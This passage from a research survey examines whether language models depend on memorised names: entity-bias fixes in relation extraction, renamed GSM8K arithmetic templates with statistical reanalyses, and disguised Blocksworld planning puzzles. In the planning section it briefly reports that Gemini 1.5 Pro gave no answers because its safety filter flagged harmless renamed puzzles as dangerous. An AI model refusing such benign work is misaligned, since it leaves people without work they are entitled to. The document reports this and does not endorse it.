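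CoRE raised LUKE's F1 on the ordinary TACRED test from 72.7 to 74.6. On a filtered test that kept only the examples where the names alone suggest a wrong answer, its F1, averaged equally across relations, rose far more, from 51.9 to 69.3. But the filter practically guarantees a gain, because the answer the names suggest is always wrong on this test, and CoRE subtracts most from that answer. He, Chu and colleagues (2025) add in *Rethinking Relation Extraction* that filtering removed many of the "no relation" examples, so a model could raise its score just by predicting a relation more often.

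CoRE's effect varies across tests that change the names instead of filtering the examples. It raised LUKE's score from 45.0 to 61.7 on ENTRED, but only from 44.4 to 47.9 on a renamed test that He and colleagues built. Wang, Mo and colleagues found that it slightly lowered RoBERTa's score on ENTRED, from 62.3 to 61.2. They point out that CoRE's weights were tuned on data with the original names, where relying on names helps.

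### The causal account

Wang, Mo and colleagues see masking, random substitution and CoRE as rough attempts at the same calculation, which they define using a causal diagram. Its variables are the input text *X*, the entities *E* and the predicted relation *Y*. Arrows run from *X* and *E* to *Y* because the model uses both the text and the model's own associations with the names. A third arrow points from *E* to *X* if people write sentences with an entity already in mind, or from *X* to *E* if the text comes first. The direction can't be determined from data, because the first reading gives P(*E*) P(*X*|*E*) and the second gives P(*X*) P(*E*|*X*), and both products equal the probability of finding that text and that entity together.

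An ordinary prediction from the text weights each entity by how often it goes with that text:

P(*Y*|*X*) = Σ_E P(*Y*|*X*,*E*) P(*E*|*X*).

The adjusted prediction weights each entity by how common it is overall:

P(*Y*|do(*X*)) = Σ_E P(*Y*|*X*,*E*) P(*E*).

The notation do(*X*) means setting the text by hand instead of observing it together with the names that usually accompany it. The method keeps the sentence, inserts every possible entity in turn, and averages the predictions. Suppose a model gives "founder" a probability of 0.9 for Gates and Microsoft but 0.1 for every other pair, and Gates and Microsoft make up 1% of all pairs. The adjusted probability is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.11, and the model predicts "visitor".

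The derivation has two weak points. The paper defines *X* as the raw input, but the raw input already contains the names and leaves only one possible *E*. *X* therefore has to mean the sentence with the names blanked out. The derivation also depends on the direction of the third arrow, which can't be determined from data. If the text determines the entity, setting the text also sets the entity, so P(*Y*|do(*X*)) equals P(*Y*|*X*) and there is nothing to adjust. Averaging over names is still a reasonable way to find out what the text contributes by itself, but the diagram doesn't prove that it is the right correction.

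Nobody can run a model on every possible name, so any method has to approximate the average. Wang, Mo and colleagues argue that earlier methods do this badly, partly because they give the model sentences without names, or names without a sentence, which look nothing like normal text. They intervene on the input instead. A neural network processes text in layers, and if the first layer contains nothing specific to Bill Gates, no such information can reach the later layers and bias the prediction. Changing the input also takes little compute, since it doesn't require running the rest of the model, and it may be the only option with a commercial chatbot. But the method introduces another approximation, because it averages the model's inputs while the formula averages its predictions. The two generally differ because the layers in between aren't linear.

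### Blending a name with its neighbours

Their first method needs access to the model's weights. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and tokens with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. For each token in a name, the method finds the three nearest tokens and takes the region that the four points span, which consists of all their weighted averages:

*w*₀*v*₀ + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + *w*₃*v*₃, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

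During fine-tuning, a random point from this region replaces the token's embedding each time. When the model is in use, the centre of the region replaces it. A point between Bill Gates, Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos should still represent a person, and perhaps a technology executive, but no longer the founder of Microsoft.

That illustration simplifies the experiment. RoBERTa's embeddings represent tokens, not people, so the method looks for neighbours of "Bill" and "Gates" separately. Those neighbours may not come from the names of similar people.

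The table compares this method with the alternatives. For relation extraction, the models were versions of RoBERTa, and the test with replaced names was ENTRED. For reading comprehension, the models were versions of SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, tested on TriviaQA questions with either the original answers or the substitutes from Yan and colleagues. The reading comprehension scores are the percentage of answers that match exactly.

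| Treatment | Relations, original names | Relations, replaced names | Reading, original answers | Reading, replaced answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.1 | 62.3 | 79.1 | 63.1 |
| Masking | 61.4 | 61.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| Random same-type substitution | 66.6 | 65.8 | 76.4 | 70.8 |
| Similar entities | 70.8 | 68.0 | 77.0 | 72.2 |

Masking closed the gap between the two relation tests by lowering the score on the original names, without improving the score on the replaced ones. Random substitution raised the score on the replaced names by 3.5 points but lowered it on the original names by 4.5. Blending in similar entities had the best tradeoff of the three, with a gain of 5.7 points on the replaced names and a loss of 0.3 on the original ones.

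The evidence that similar entities help is weaker in reading comprehension. Wang, Mo and colleagues applied the blending to training passages in which they had already substituted the answers, so most of the 9.1-point gain over no treatment probably comes from the substitution. Blending added 1.4 points, which is about as much as the score for substitution alone varied between training runs.

Writing each entity's type next to its name is simpler and worked about as well in relation extraction. With this change alone, RoBERTa scored 74.6 on the original names and 68.9 on the replaced ones, both higher than with similar entities alone. Combining the two methods raised the scores to 75.3 and 71.8, so similar entities do seem to provide more specific information than "person" or "organisation".

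### Defining a placeholder by examples

Users of a commercial model can't edit its embeddings, so the second method does something similar in the prompt. It has four steps:

1. Replace each name with a placeholder, such as "subject_entity".
2. Ask the model to name two entities similar to the original.
3. Define the placeholder as any one of the three, in shuffled order.
4. Put the definitions in front of the rewritten text and ask the question.

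In the Gates example, the definitions allow three people and three companies. Of the nine possible pairs, only Gates and Microsoft match a founder with a company he founded. The prompt still leaves some hints, because Gates, Jobs and Bezos are all famous for founding companies.

Wang, Mo and colleagues tested the prompt on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, using texts that contradict what the model has memorised. For relation extraction, they put each pair of names into a sentence from another example whose entities had the same types but a different relation. For reading comprehension, they used passages with swapped answers. The best alternative prompt presented the text as something Bob had said and asked for Bob's opinion. Without extra task instructions, the model answered 20.5 percentage points more reading questions correctly with the four-step prompt than with the best alternative,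 and the four-step prompt lowered the memorisation ratio in relation extraction by 17.6 points. They didn't report results on ordinary texts, where what a model has memorised is often correct.

Removing the definitions from the prompt cut the memorisation ratio to 0, but it also cut F1 from 71.8 to 37.9. The ratio of 0 is expected, because a model given only "subject_entity" has no name to link to memorised facts. The prompt also no longer shows whether the subject is a person, a company or a city, and many relations are possible only between certain types. A placeholder such as PERSON_1 might have recovered much of the lost F1, judging by how well BERT did with types alone in place of names, but this comparison didn't include one.

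The definitions can also let the model rely on memorised facts again. When Wang, Mo and colleagues did not shuffle the lists, so that Gates and Microsoft held the same position in their respective lists, the memorisation ratio rose sharply, apparently because the model matched up the original pair. Leaving the original names out of the lists still gave better results than prompts without placeholders.

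### Retests on other data and newer models

These models date from 2019 to 2022, and apparently nobody has rerun the four-step prompt on a recent one. *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction* (Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) retested the embedding method on its own renamed version of TACRED, though with the same generation of models. RoBERTa scored 61.5 without treatment, 60.6 with masking, 61.2 with random substitution and 67.5 with similar entities. Similar entities kept their advantage, but random substitution no longer helped.

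The benefit varied by subject. On biomedical texts, using similar entities raised the score on replaced names from 47.9 to 52.5. On financial texts it raised the score only from 72.7 to 73.7, but renaming had lowered the score there by just 2.4 points. Mensah and colleagues' own method blends each name with random noise instead of similar entities, and the model learns how much noise to use. This method did slightly better than using similar entities with LUKE and about equally well with RoBERTa.

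The largest gains came from training on renamed copies. He and colleagues replaced the names in the TACRED test sentences with names from Wikidata, a public database, that revealed little about the relation. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to pick the most natural-sounding version. The score of the model LUKE fell from 70.8 on the original test to 44.4 on the renamed one. They then fine-tuned LUKE on sentences paired with renamed copies, penalising it when its predictions for the two differed, and it reached 62.4 on the renamed test and 69.9 on the original. With only the method's other component, and no renamed copies, the score was 45.8. The training names came from TACRED's training set and the test names from Wikidata, so the gain can't be due simply to familiarity with the new names.

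Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations*, found much the same with whole documents. They replaced each name with one of the same narrow type, such as a song with another song, and gave each alias its own substitute. They drew the new names at random, five times for each document, without searching for ones that caused errors. The score of their best trained model still fell from 79.3 to 57.0. Most of the drop came from relations that the models no longer found. For one model, the share of true relations it found fell from 65.5% to 37.3%, while the share of its answers that were correct fell only from 84.6% to 81.5%. The new names were also much more obscure than the old ones, which may explain part of the drop.

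Training on renamed copies brought the best model's score on the renamed documents back up to 68.9 but lowered its score on the originals to 77.5. As with LUKE, the training made the model less sensitive to names without making it better at ordinary text.

Meng and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo with three solved documents in the prompt. Its F1 fell from 32.4 to 23.1 when the names changed. Adding a renamed copy of each solved document, with an explanation that only the names differed, raised F1 to 34.3 with the original names and 25.1 with the changed names, leaving the gap almost the same.

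The most recent test is in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (Efeoglu and Paschke, 2026). Five small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, had to identify the direction of a relation, for instance whether Aage is Niels Bohr's child or father. Replacing the names lowered the average score from 46.7 to 43.0 on one dataset, but only from 55.9 to 55.0 on another, where the difference could be due to chance.

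Results for individual models are erratic. In one setting, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 69.6 to 14.4 with substitute names but only to 53.4 with the names masked as XXX and YYY. Both changes remove the familiar names, so that loss can't explain why substitution lowered the score so much more than masking. In another setting, masking raised the score of Flan-T5, an older Google model, from 40.2 to 49.3.

The software also failed to replace some names. It turned "Niels Bohr and his son Aage" into "Devin Rodriguez and his son Aage", for example, and Efeoglu and Paschke didn't count how many names it missed. The answer key also conflicts with some of the prompts. It gives "child" as the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr, but those prompts define "child" to mean that the object is the subject's child, which would make Niels the son. Efeoglu and Paschke warn against reading the drops as proof of memorisation.

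## School arithmetic with new names and numbers

Names can legitimately help in relation extraction, but they hardly ever matter in a school arithmetic problem. If Sophia and Claire peel shrimps at the same speed, the answer is the same for both, and a model that solves the problem for only one of them is affected by an irrelevant detail. New numbers, however, change the answer and can also make the sums harder, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model had memorised the original problem.

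*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) changed the names and numbers in problems from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Developers have used GSM8K so widely to compare models that its test questions may have ended up in the training data, so a high score could come partly from memory.

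### From a problem to a template

Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 GSM8K test problems and turned each into a template, with slots for the names and numbers, a list of allowed values for each slot, and conditions that keep the answer a whole number. "Names" here covers foods, places and currencies as well as people. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print one of the shorter templates. Slightly reworded, it runs:

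> [Name] peels *a* [food] per minute and fries *b* of them in *t* minutes. How many minutes does she need to peel and fry *n*?

| Slot | Allowed values |
| --- | --- |
| Name | Sophia, Claire, Sarah and others |
| Food | shrimps, onions, clams and others |
| *a* | 4 to 15 |
| *b* | 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 50 |
| *t* | 5 to 20 |
| *n* | 60, 70, 80 and so on up to 200 |

The conditions are that *a* and *b* both divide *n*, and the solution is *n*/*a* + (*n*/*b*) × *t*. Suppose Sophia peels *a* = 6 shrimps a minute, fries *b* = 30 in *t* = 10 minutes and needs *n* = 90. This takes her 15 + 30 = 45 minutes. Changing only the names gives Claire and her onions, with the same steps and the same answer. Changing only the numbers might have Sophia peel 5 shrimps a minute and fry 25 in 7 minutes, with 150 to prepare. The same steps then give 30 + 42 = 72 minutes.

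Mirzadeh and colleagues read 10 random versions of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right. They then drew 50 versions of each template and arranged the resulting 5,000 questions into 50 test sets, each containing one version of every problem. Each model saw eight solved examples and wrote out its reasoning before answering. Tighidet and colleagues later used templates in a similar way for encyclopedia passages.

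### Results for 25 models

Accuracy on the new versions was lower than on the 100 originals for 22 of the 25 models. The paper says accuracy dropped for all 25, but its table shows increases for o1-mini and two versions of Llama 3.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% |
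| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made sets in which only the names or only the numbers changed. With new names, a model's score on the original problems was typically close to the middle of its scores on the 50 new sets. With new numbers, the scores were lower and more spread out, and changing both names and numbers strengthened these effects. So the names from GSM8K gave the models little or no advantage on average, unlike the names in TACRED.

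The paper nevertheless draws a sweeping conclusion. It hypothesises that current language models can't reason logically and instead reproduce steps they saw in training. Besides the drop, it cites the spread between test sets. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, and scores varied somewhat even when only the names changed, which Mirzadeh and colleagues would not expect from a pupil who understood the mathematics. (They also added clauses to the problems, and a single supposedly irrelevant one, such as a remark that five of the kiwis were rather small, cost one model more than 65 points.)

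Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) point out in the ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that some spread in scores is unavoidable. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each of 100 independent questions, its score will vary with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.79 × 0.21), or about 4.1 points. Gemma2-9B's scores varied less than this, with a standard deviation of 3.0.

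In a reply added to the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues object to treating a reasoner's answers as flips of a weighted coin. They argue that a model that really understood a problem would solve either all the renamed versions or none, since the arithmetic is identical. But Gemma2-9B solved some renamed versions of a problem and failed others. They had set the models to pick the most probable next token every time, so randomness in the output shouldn't explain this.

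I think both sides are right about different things. Changing names does change individual answers, but it changes them both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and the effects roughly cancel. This is a kind of fragility, but not the kind we would expect from a model relying on names it had memorized from GSM8K.

### Fifty versions of one problem

Researchers disagree about whether the overall drop is real. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared each model's 50 new scores with its original score and found a significant difference for most models. Their test treats the original score as exact, although it comes from only 100 questions and could easily be several points off. Ivanova and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty and found that only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, while one did better. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant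 under those assumptions, which they don't share.

Two of those four results look like mistakes in the original table. The table lists the same average and spread on the new questions for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version (trained further to follow instructions), as it does for Llama3-8b and its counterpart and for three other pairs. Different models are very unlikely to match this closely, so someone probably copied one model's figures into both rows. If so, Gemma-7b's drop from 50.0% to 25.6% and Llama3-8b's rise from 61.0% to 74.6% would each compare two different models.

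*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran 20 of the 25 models. Gemma-7b barely changed (48.0% to 47.7%), while Llama3-8b fell from 55.0% to 47.4%. Other scores also changed between the studies. Gemma-2-2b solved 46% of the original problems in 2024 but 24% in the rerun, perhaps because of small differences in the prompt or model version. The average drop over the 20 models was still similar, 5.9 points in the first study and 5.3 in the second.

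Because Długosz and colleagues had the individual answers, they could also account for the fact that versions of one template aren't independent. A model that can solve one version of the shrimp problem can probably solve most of the others. The largest model in the rerun, Gemma-2-27b-it, got every version right or every version wrong for 56% of the templates. Its 5,000 answers therefore contain much less information than answers to 5,000 unrelated questions would.

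They used a mixed model, which gives each template its own level of difficulty:

Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id).

"Correct" records whether the answer was right, "Variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, and "Id" identifies the template. Written out in full, with *p* as the chance of a right answer, the formula is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁ × Variant + *u*_Id.

The last term, *u*_Id, raises or lowers the odds for every version of one template. The coefficient of interest is β₁, usually reported as the odds ratio e^β₁. An odds ratio of 1 means that new versions are no harder than the originals. For phi-2 it was 0.23. If phi-2 had an 80% chance of solving an original problem, or odds of 4 to 1, its odds on a new version would fall to 4 × 0.23 = 0.92 to 1, a 48% chance.

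To see how far chance could explain such a figure, Długosz and colleagues refitted the model up to 2,000 times. Each time they drew 100 templates at random, with repeats allowed, keeping all the answers to each template together. The *p*-value is twice the share of fits in which β₁ had the less common sign.

Eight of the 20 models showed a significant drop at the usual 5% level. But 20 tests at that level would produce one false positive on average even if there were no real drops. The Holm–Bonferroni correction guards against this by multiplying the smallest *p*-value by 20, the next by 19, and so on. After the correction, only phi-2's drop remained significant. Phi-3.5-mini had the second-smallest *p*-value, which rose from 0.013 to 0.25.

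The other 19 models may also have been affected. The correction is designed to avoid even one false alarm, so it can miss real effects. Eight significant results is a lot more than one, and 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because many of the models are closely related and all of them took the same 100 original problems. If those originals happened to be slightly easier than their templates, every model would seem to drop. When Ivanova and colleagues pooled seven less closely related models, they found weak evidence of a drop, with a *p*-value of 0.047 or 0.078 depending on which seven they chose.

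A test with 100 templates also can't detect small effects in a single model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 7.1-point drop in the rerun wasn't statistically significant. For Phi-3-medium, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.13 to 1.56, so the data fit a severe drop about as well as an improvement. Detecting small effects would require more templates. More versions of each template would hardly help, because there would still be only one original to compare them with.

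The rerun also used old models, none with more than 27 billion parameters. Długosz and colleagues left out OpenAI's models, partly because of the cost. Their results undermine the claim that the 2024 data showed a general failure of reasoning, but they don't establish how newer or larger models behave.

### Larger numbers

Even a real drop in accuracy could result from larger numbers that make the arithmetic harder. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the example template in the *GSM-Symbolic* paper can't produce the problem it came from, in which a child has 62 toys, because the template allows only totals between 100 and 500. From a separate test of addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was under one percentage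 point.

Długosz and colleagues checked all 100 templates and found the same tendency. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.12. This means that, for some cut-off, the share of numbers at or below it is 12 percentage points higher in the original problems than in the new versions. The shift is clear even without the reported *p*-value (*p* < 0.001), which assumes that the numbers are independent, the same error they criticise in others.

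Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They widened the number ranges slightly to get enough valid versions, and argue that the models could handle the resulting numbers. When they checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. This small difference grows over several steps. If a problem takes four steps and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all four right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. Such errors could explain about 2 of the 7.9 points that the model lost.

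To separate the two effects, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a score for the size of its numbers:

γ = Σ log₁₀(*n*),

where the sum runs over every whole number written in digits. A problem with the numbers 3 and 15 scores 0.48 + 1.18, or about 1.65. One with 12 and 150 scores 1.08 + 2.18, or about 3.26. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers, so γ goes up by 1 whenever their product becomes ten times larger. It is a rough measure. It ignores fractions, decimals and numbers written as words, and it doesn't count the intermediate results, where a small question can produce large numbers.

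They then added γ to the mixed model, so that β₁ compares new versions with originals whose numbers are equally large. The table covers the eight models whose drop was significant before this correction.

| Model | Original problems | New versions | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 |
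| Gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Four of the eight drops remained significant: those of phi-2, Gemma-2-9b, Mathstral and Llama-3-8B. After correction for multiple tests, only phi-2's was significant, as before. Długosz and colleagues say that large numbers account for the significance of the other four drops. This is true, but it doesn't mean that large numbers explain most of each drop. Gemma-2b's drop lost significance because it had been close to the threshold, but its odds ratio only moved from 0.42 to 0.49, so most of the estimated drop remains. The larger numbers seem to explain a big part of the drop only for Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral.

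A different experiment gives better evidence that arithmetic was the problem, at least for phi-2. Długosz and colleagues asked the models to write a short Python program to do the calculations. Phi-2's score on the original problems rose only from 60.0% to 63.0%, but its score on the new versions rose from 39.7% to 66.6%. So it could set up the new problems but was getting the calculations wrong. Phi-2's drop, the largest in the rerun and the only one to survive correction, was therefore probably not a failure of reasoning in the sense that Mirzadeh and colleagues meant. γ explained little of that drop, which suggests that it misses much of what makes a calculation hard.

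The original explanation fits Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral better. Large numbers didn't account for their drops, but the drops were no longer significant when the solved examples in the prompt were worded differently. Długosz and colleagues think these two models were repeating patterns from their training data. But the effect was so close to the significance threshold that changing the prompt could have made it non-significant by chance.

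### The same templates in fifteen languages

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (October 2026) is the most careful new version of the benchmark. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues corrected the English templates and had native speakers translate them into 14 other languages, with local currencies and units. A program checks that each template can reproduce its original problem, which the toy template could not do. The researchers also reviewed every template on which Claude Opus 4.8 made a mistake, and found that some questions had two defensible answers.

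They tested open models from several recent families, including Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3. Across 705 combinations of model and language, accuracy was 3.14 points lower on the new versions than on the originals. The gap didn't depend on how good the model was. In English the gap was 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 4.0, so it may be zero. In Russian it was 5.5 points, with an interval from 4.6 to 6.5.

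This fits poorly with the idea that the drop comes from memorised test questions. GSM8K is in English and the translations were new, so memory of the wording should help most with the English originals and make the gap largest in English, but it was smallest there. Models might still remember a problem's numbers or answer and recognise them in translation, but it is hard to see why that would help more in Russian. The average drop is now small, and it combines the effects of new names and new numbers. Only the names-only sets from 2024 isolate the effect of the names.

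A single model's result remains imprecise. Enevoldsen and colleagues estimate that a model's score in one language has a standard error of 2.29 points with 100 templates, and that halving that error would take about 400.

### Searching for versions that models fail

An average can hide versions that a model reliably gets wrong. Mondorf and colleagues went looking for them, using seven models from Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen-2.5-72B. The *GSM-Symbolic* part of their study works like this:

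1. For each template, collect 200 of the model's correct solutions and record its internal activity as it writes them.
2. Give the model a new version and measure how far its internal activity is from that of the correct solutions. The greater the distance, the more difficult the version is for this model.
3. Swap one name or number at a time, keep the 16 most difficult versions found so far, and repeat for 15 rounds.

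The distance predicts errors fairly well. For Llama-3.1-8B, 80% of the time, a version the model got wrong had a greater distance than one it got right. After six rounds, the model's accuracy on the 16 versions kept for a typical template had fallen to zero.

Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy was 17.6% lower across all the versions the search tried than on the original problems, and 9.7% lower across the same number of random versions. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. Size alone didn't determine how far accuracy fell, since Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost as large, dropped by only 2.3% in the same search.

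Like the scores from the renaming loop in ENTRED, these are worst-case figures. Mondorf and colleagues suspect that the cause is superficial cues and contaminated training data. But they kept the number ranges from *GSM-Symbolic*, so the search could pick the largest and most awkward numbers in them. They observe that medium-difficulty versions typically led to small arithmetic errors, while the most difficult ones often led to badly wrong solutions. Running the search over names alone, with the numbers fixed, would show how much of this is due to names.

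They also took versions that Llama-3.1-8B had got wrong, divided them into three groups by difficulty, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on correct solutions to each group. On templates kept out of training, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.9% with the easiest group, 81.1% with the middle group and 83.0% with the hardest. On the most difficult third of the test questions that the model had originally missed, the copy trained on the easiest group scored 36.8% and the one trained on the hardest scored 85.7%.

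The model can't simply have memorised the solutions, because the test templates were new to it. The gain may still come largely from practice at difficult sums, since all three groups had varied names and numbers and differed only in difficulty. *AbstRaL* (2025) instead trains models by rewarding them for reasoning about a problem in abstract terms.

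## Planning problems with renamed actions

In the school arithmetic problems, new numbers could make the sums harder, so a drop in accuracy didn't necessarily mean that a model had relied on memory. Planning puzzles avoid this problem because researchers can replace every meaningful word in a puzzle and its solution stays the same step for step.

### One puzzle in two vocabularies

Blocksworld is a classic test for planners, programs that look for a sequence of actions leading from a starting arrangement to a goal. It consists of blocks on a table and one hand that moves them. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block or unstack it from one. It can hold only one block at a time and can take only a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top of it.

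Mystery Blocksworld is the Blocksworld puzzle with its actions and descriptions renamed. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". A clear block has "province", and an empty hand is "harmony". *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) credits the idea to Drew McDermott, who had renamed the terms in a puzzle about delivering cargo in the same way.

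Suppose block A is on block B, and the goal is to have B on A.

| Blocksworld | Facts afterwards | Mystery Blocksworld | Facts afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | A is on B, B is on the table, A is clear, the hand is empty | Start | A craves B, planet B, province A, harmony |
| Unstack A from B | The hand holds A, B is on the table, B is clear | Feast A from B | Pain A, planet B, province B |
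| Put down A | A and B are on the table, both are clear, the hand is empty | Succumb A | Planet A and B, province A and B, harmony |
| Pick up B | The hand holds B, A is on the table, A is clear | Attack B | Pain B, planet A, province A |
| Stack B on A | B is on A, A is on the table, B is clear, the hand is empty | Overcome B from A | B craves A, planet A, province B, harmony |

The prompt gives the rules in the new vocabulary. For example, A can feast from B only if A craves B, A has province and there is harmony. All three conditions hold at the start, so a solver can check the first step without knowing that the puzzle is about blocks.

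### Why every valid plan stays valid

A state *s* is a set of facts. Each action *a* has a list of facts it requires, pre(*a*), a list it makes true, add(*a*), and a list it makes false, del(*a*). The action is possible if *s* contains everything in pre(*a*), and it leads to the state

(*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

which is *s* without the deleted facts and with the added ones.

Let *r* be a renaming that never gives two different things the same name. Then *s* contains pre(*a*) exactly when *r*(*s*) contains *r*(pre(*a*)), so an action is possible in one vocabulary exactly when its translation is possible in the other. The resulting states also match:

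*r*((*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)) = (*r*(*s*) \ *r*(del(*a*))) ∪ *r*(add(*a*)).

Applying this to each step shows that a plan reaches the goal exactly when its translation reaches the translated goal. Both plans have the same number of steps, so the translation of a shortest plan is also a shortest plan for the translated problem.

The names have to stay distinct. If "clear" and "held" both became "pain", the hand could put down a block it had never picked up, because any clear block would seem to meet the requirement of being held.

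### What the new words remove and add

The rules of a planning puzzle define everything in it, so familiar words can only reduce the reasoning needed, whereas in relation extraction a name can carry information that a model needs, such as whether something is a person or a city. "Unstack" and "on top of" suggest a physical tower, where the upper blocks have to come off first. The words also connect the puzzle to the many solved examples in a model's training data. When they are replaced, the model has to work out from the rules what it would otherwise have known.

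The new names can also cause problems. The ordinary meanings of "attack" and "feast" don't help here and may mislead a model. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro produced no answers to Mystery Blocksworld because its safety filter flagged the prompts as possibly dangerous. Random strings have no misleading meaning but are awkward to handle. In one of the researchers' versions, an action is called "j4gv801gnu2it0yj", and a model has to copy that string exactly every time it uses the action.

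### From almost none to almost all

Early language models failed almost completely on disguised problems. Valmeekam and colleagues used 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them in the standard wording, but no ordinary model solved even 5% of the disguised versions. *PlanBench* (2022), the source of these problems, attributes such drops to pattern matching, arguing that real reasoning should survive a change of names. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the standard problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of a version with random strings. In Logistics, a puzzle about deliveries, it solved 94% of the problems in the standard wording and 52% once the names were changed, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024).

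Those problems are tiny by current standards. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new tasks for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which they have since updated with newer models. There are 45 tasks in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, including Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks, lifts that carry passengers and robots that paint floor tiles. For the disguised version, they replaced the names of all actions, objects and relations with random strings. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

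| Model | Standard tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won one of the competition's tracks, solved 234 tasks. Disguising the names doesn't affect its score because it uses only the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore beat it on the standard tasks and nearly matched it on the disguised ones.

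Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 tasks may partly be chance, since some scores rose in the disguised version. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 35 Blocksworld tasks in the standard version and 39 in the disguised one. GPT-5's loss of 53 tasks is much harder to attribute to chance.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated substantially more reasoning on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Comparing scores alone therefore understates the effect of the disguise.

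Recognising the original domains may explain part of the model's success, but renaming affected its results about equally whether or not it recognised them. Its reasoning regularly identified four domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from their structure, for instance by noticing that a puzzle involved pushing boxes around a grid. It never identified the other four. When the results are added up by domain, the number of solved tasks fell from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

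### How "attack" comes to mean "pick up"

A model that can solve a puzzle in which "attack" means "pick up" must represent the new meaning internally. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, looked for this representation in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They wrote 300 four-block puzzles and rewrote each in the original Mystery vocabulary and 14 others, and later tried five more. Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of words.

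| Words for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Kind of words | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Standard | 96% |
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | Random letters | 65% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | Loosely mystical | 48% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | Original disguise | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | Invented words | 29% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | Cooking | 27% |
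| release, grasp, separate, combine | Roughly the opposite meanings | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | Gardening | 5% |

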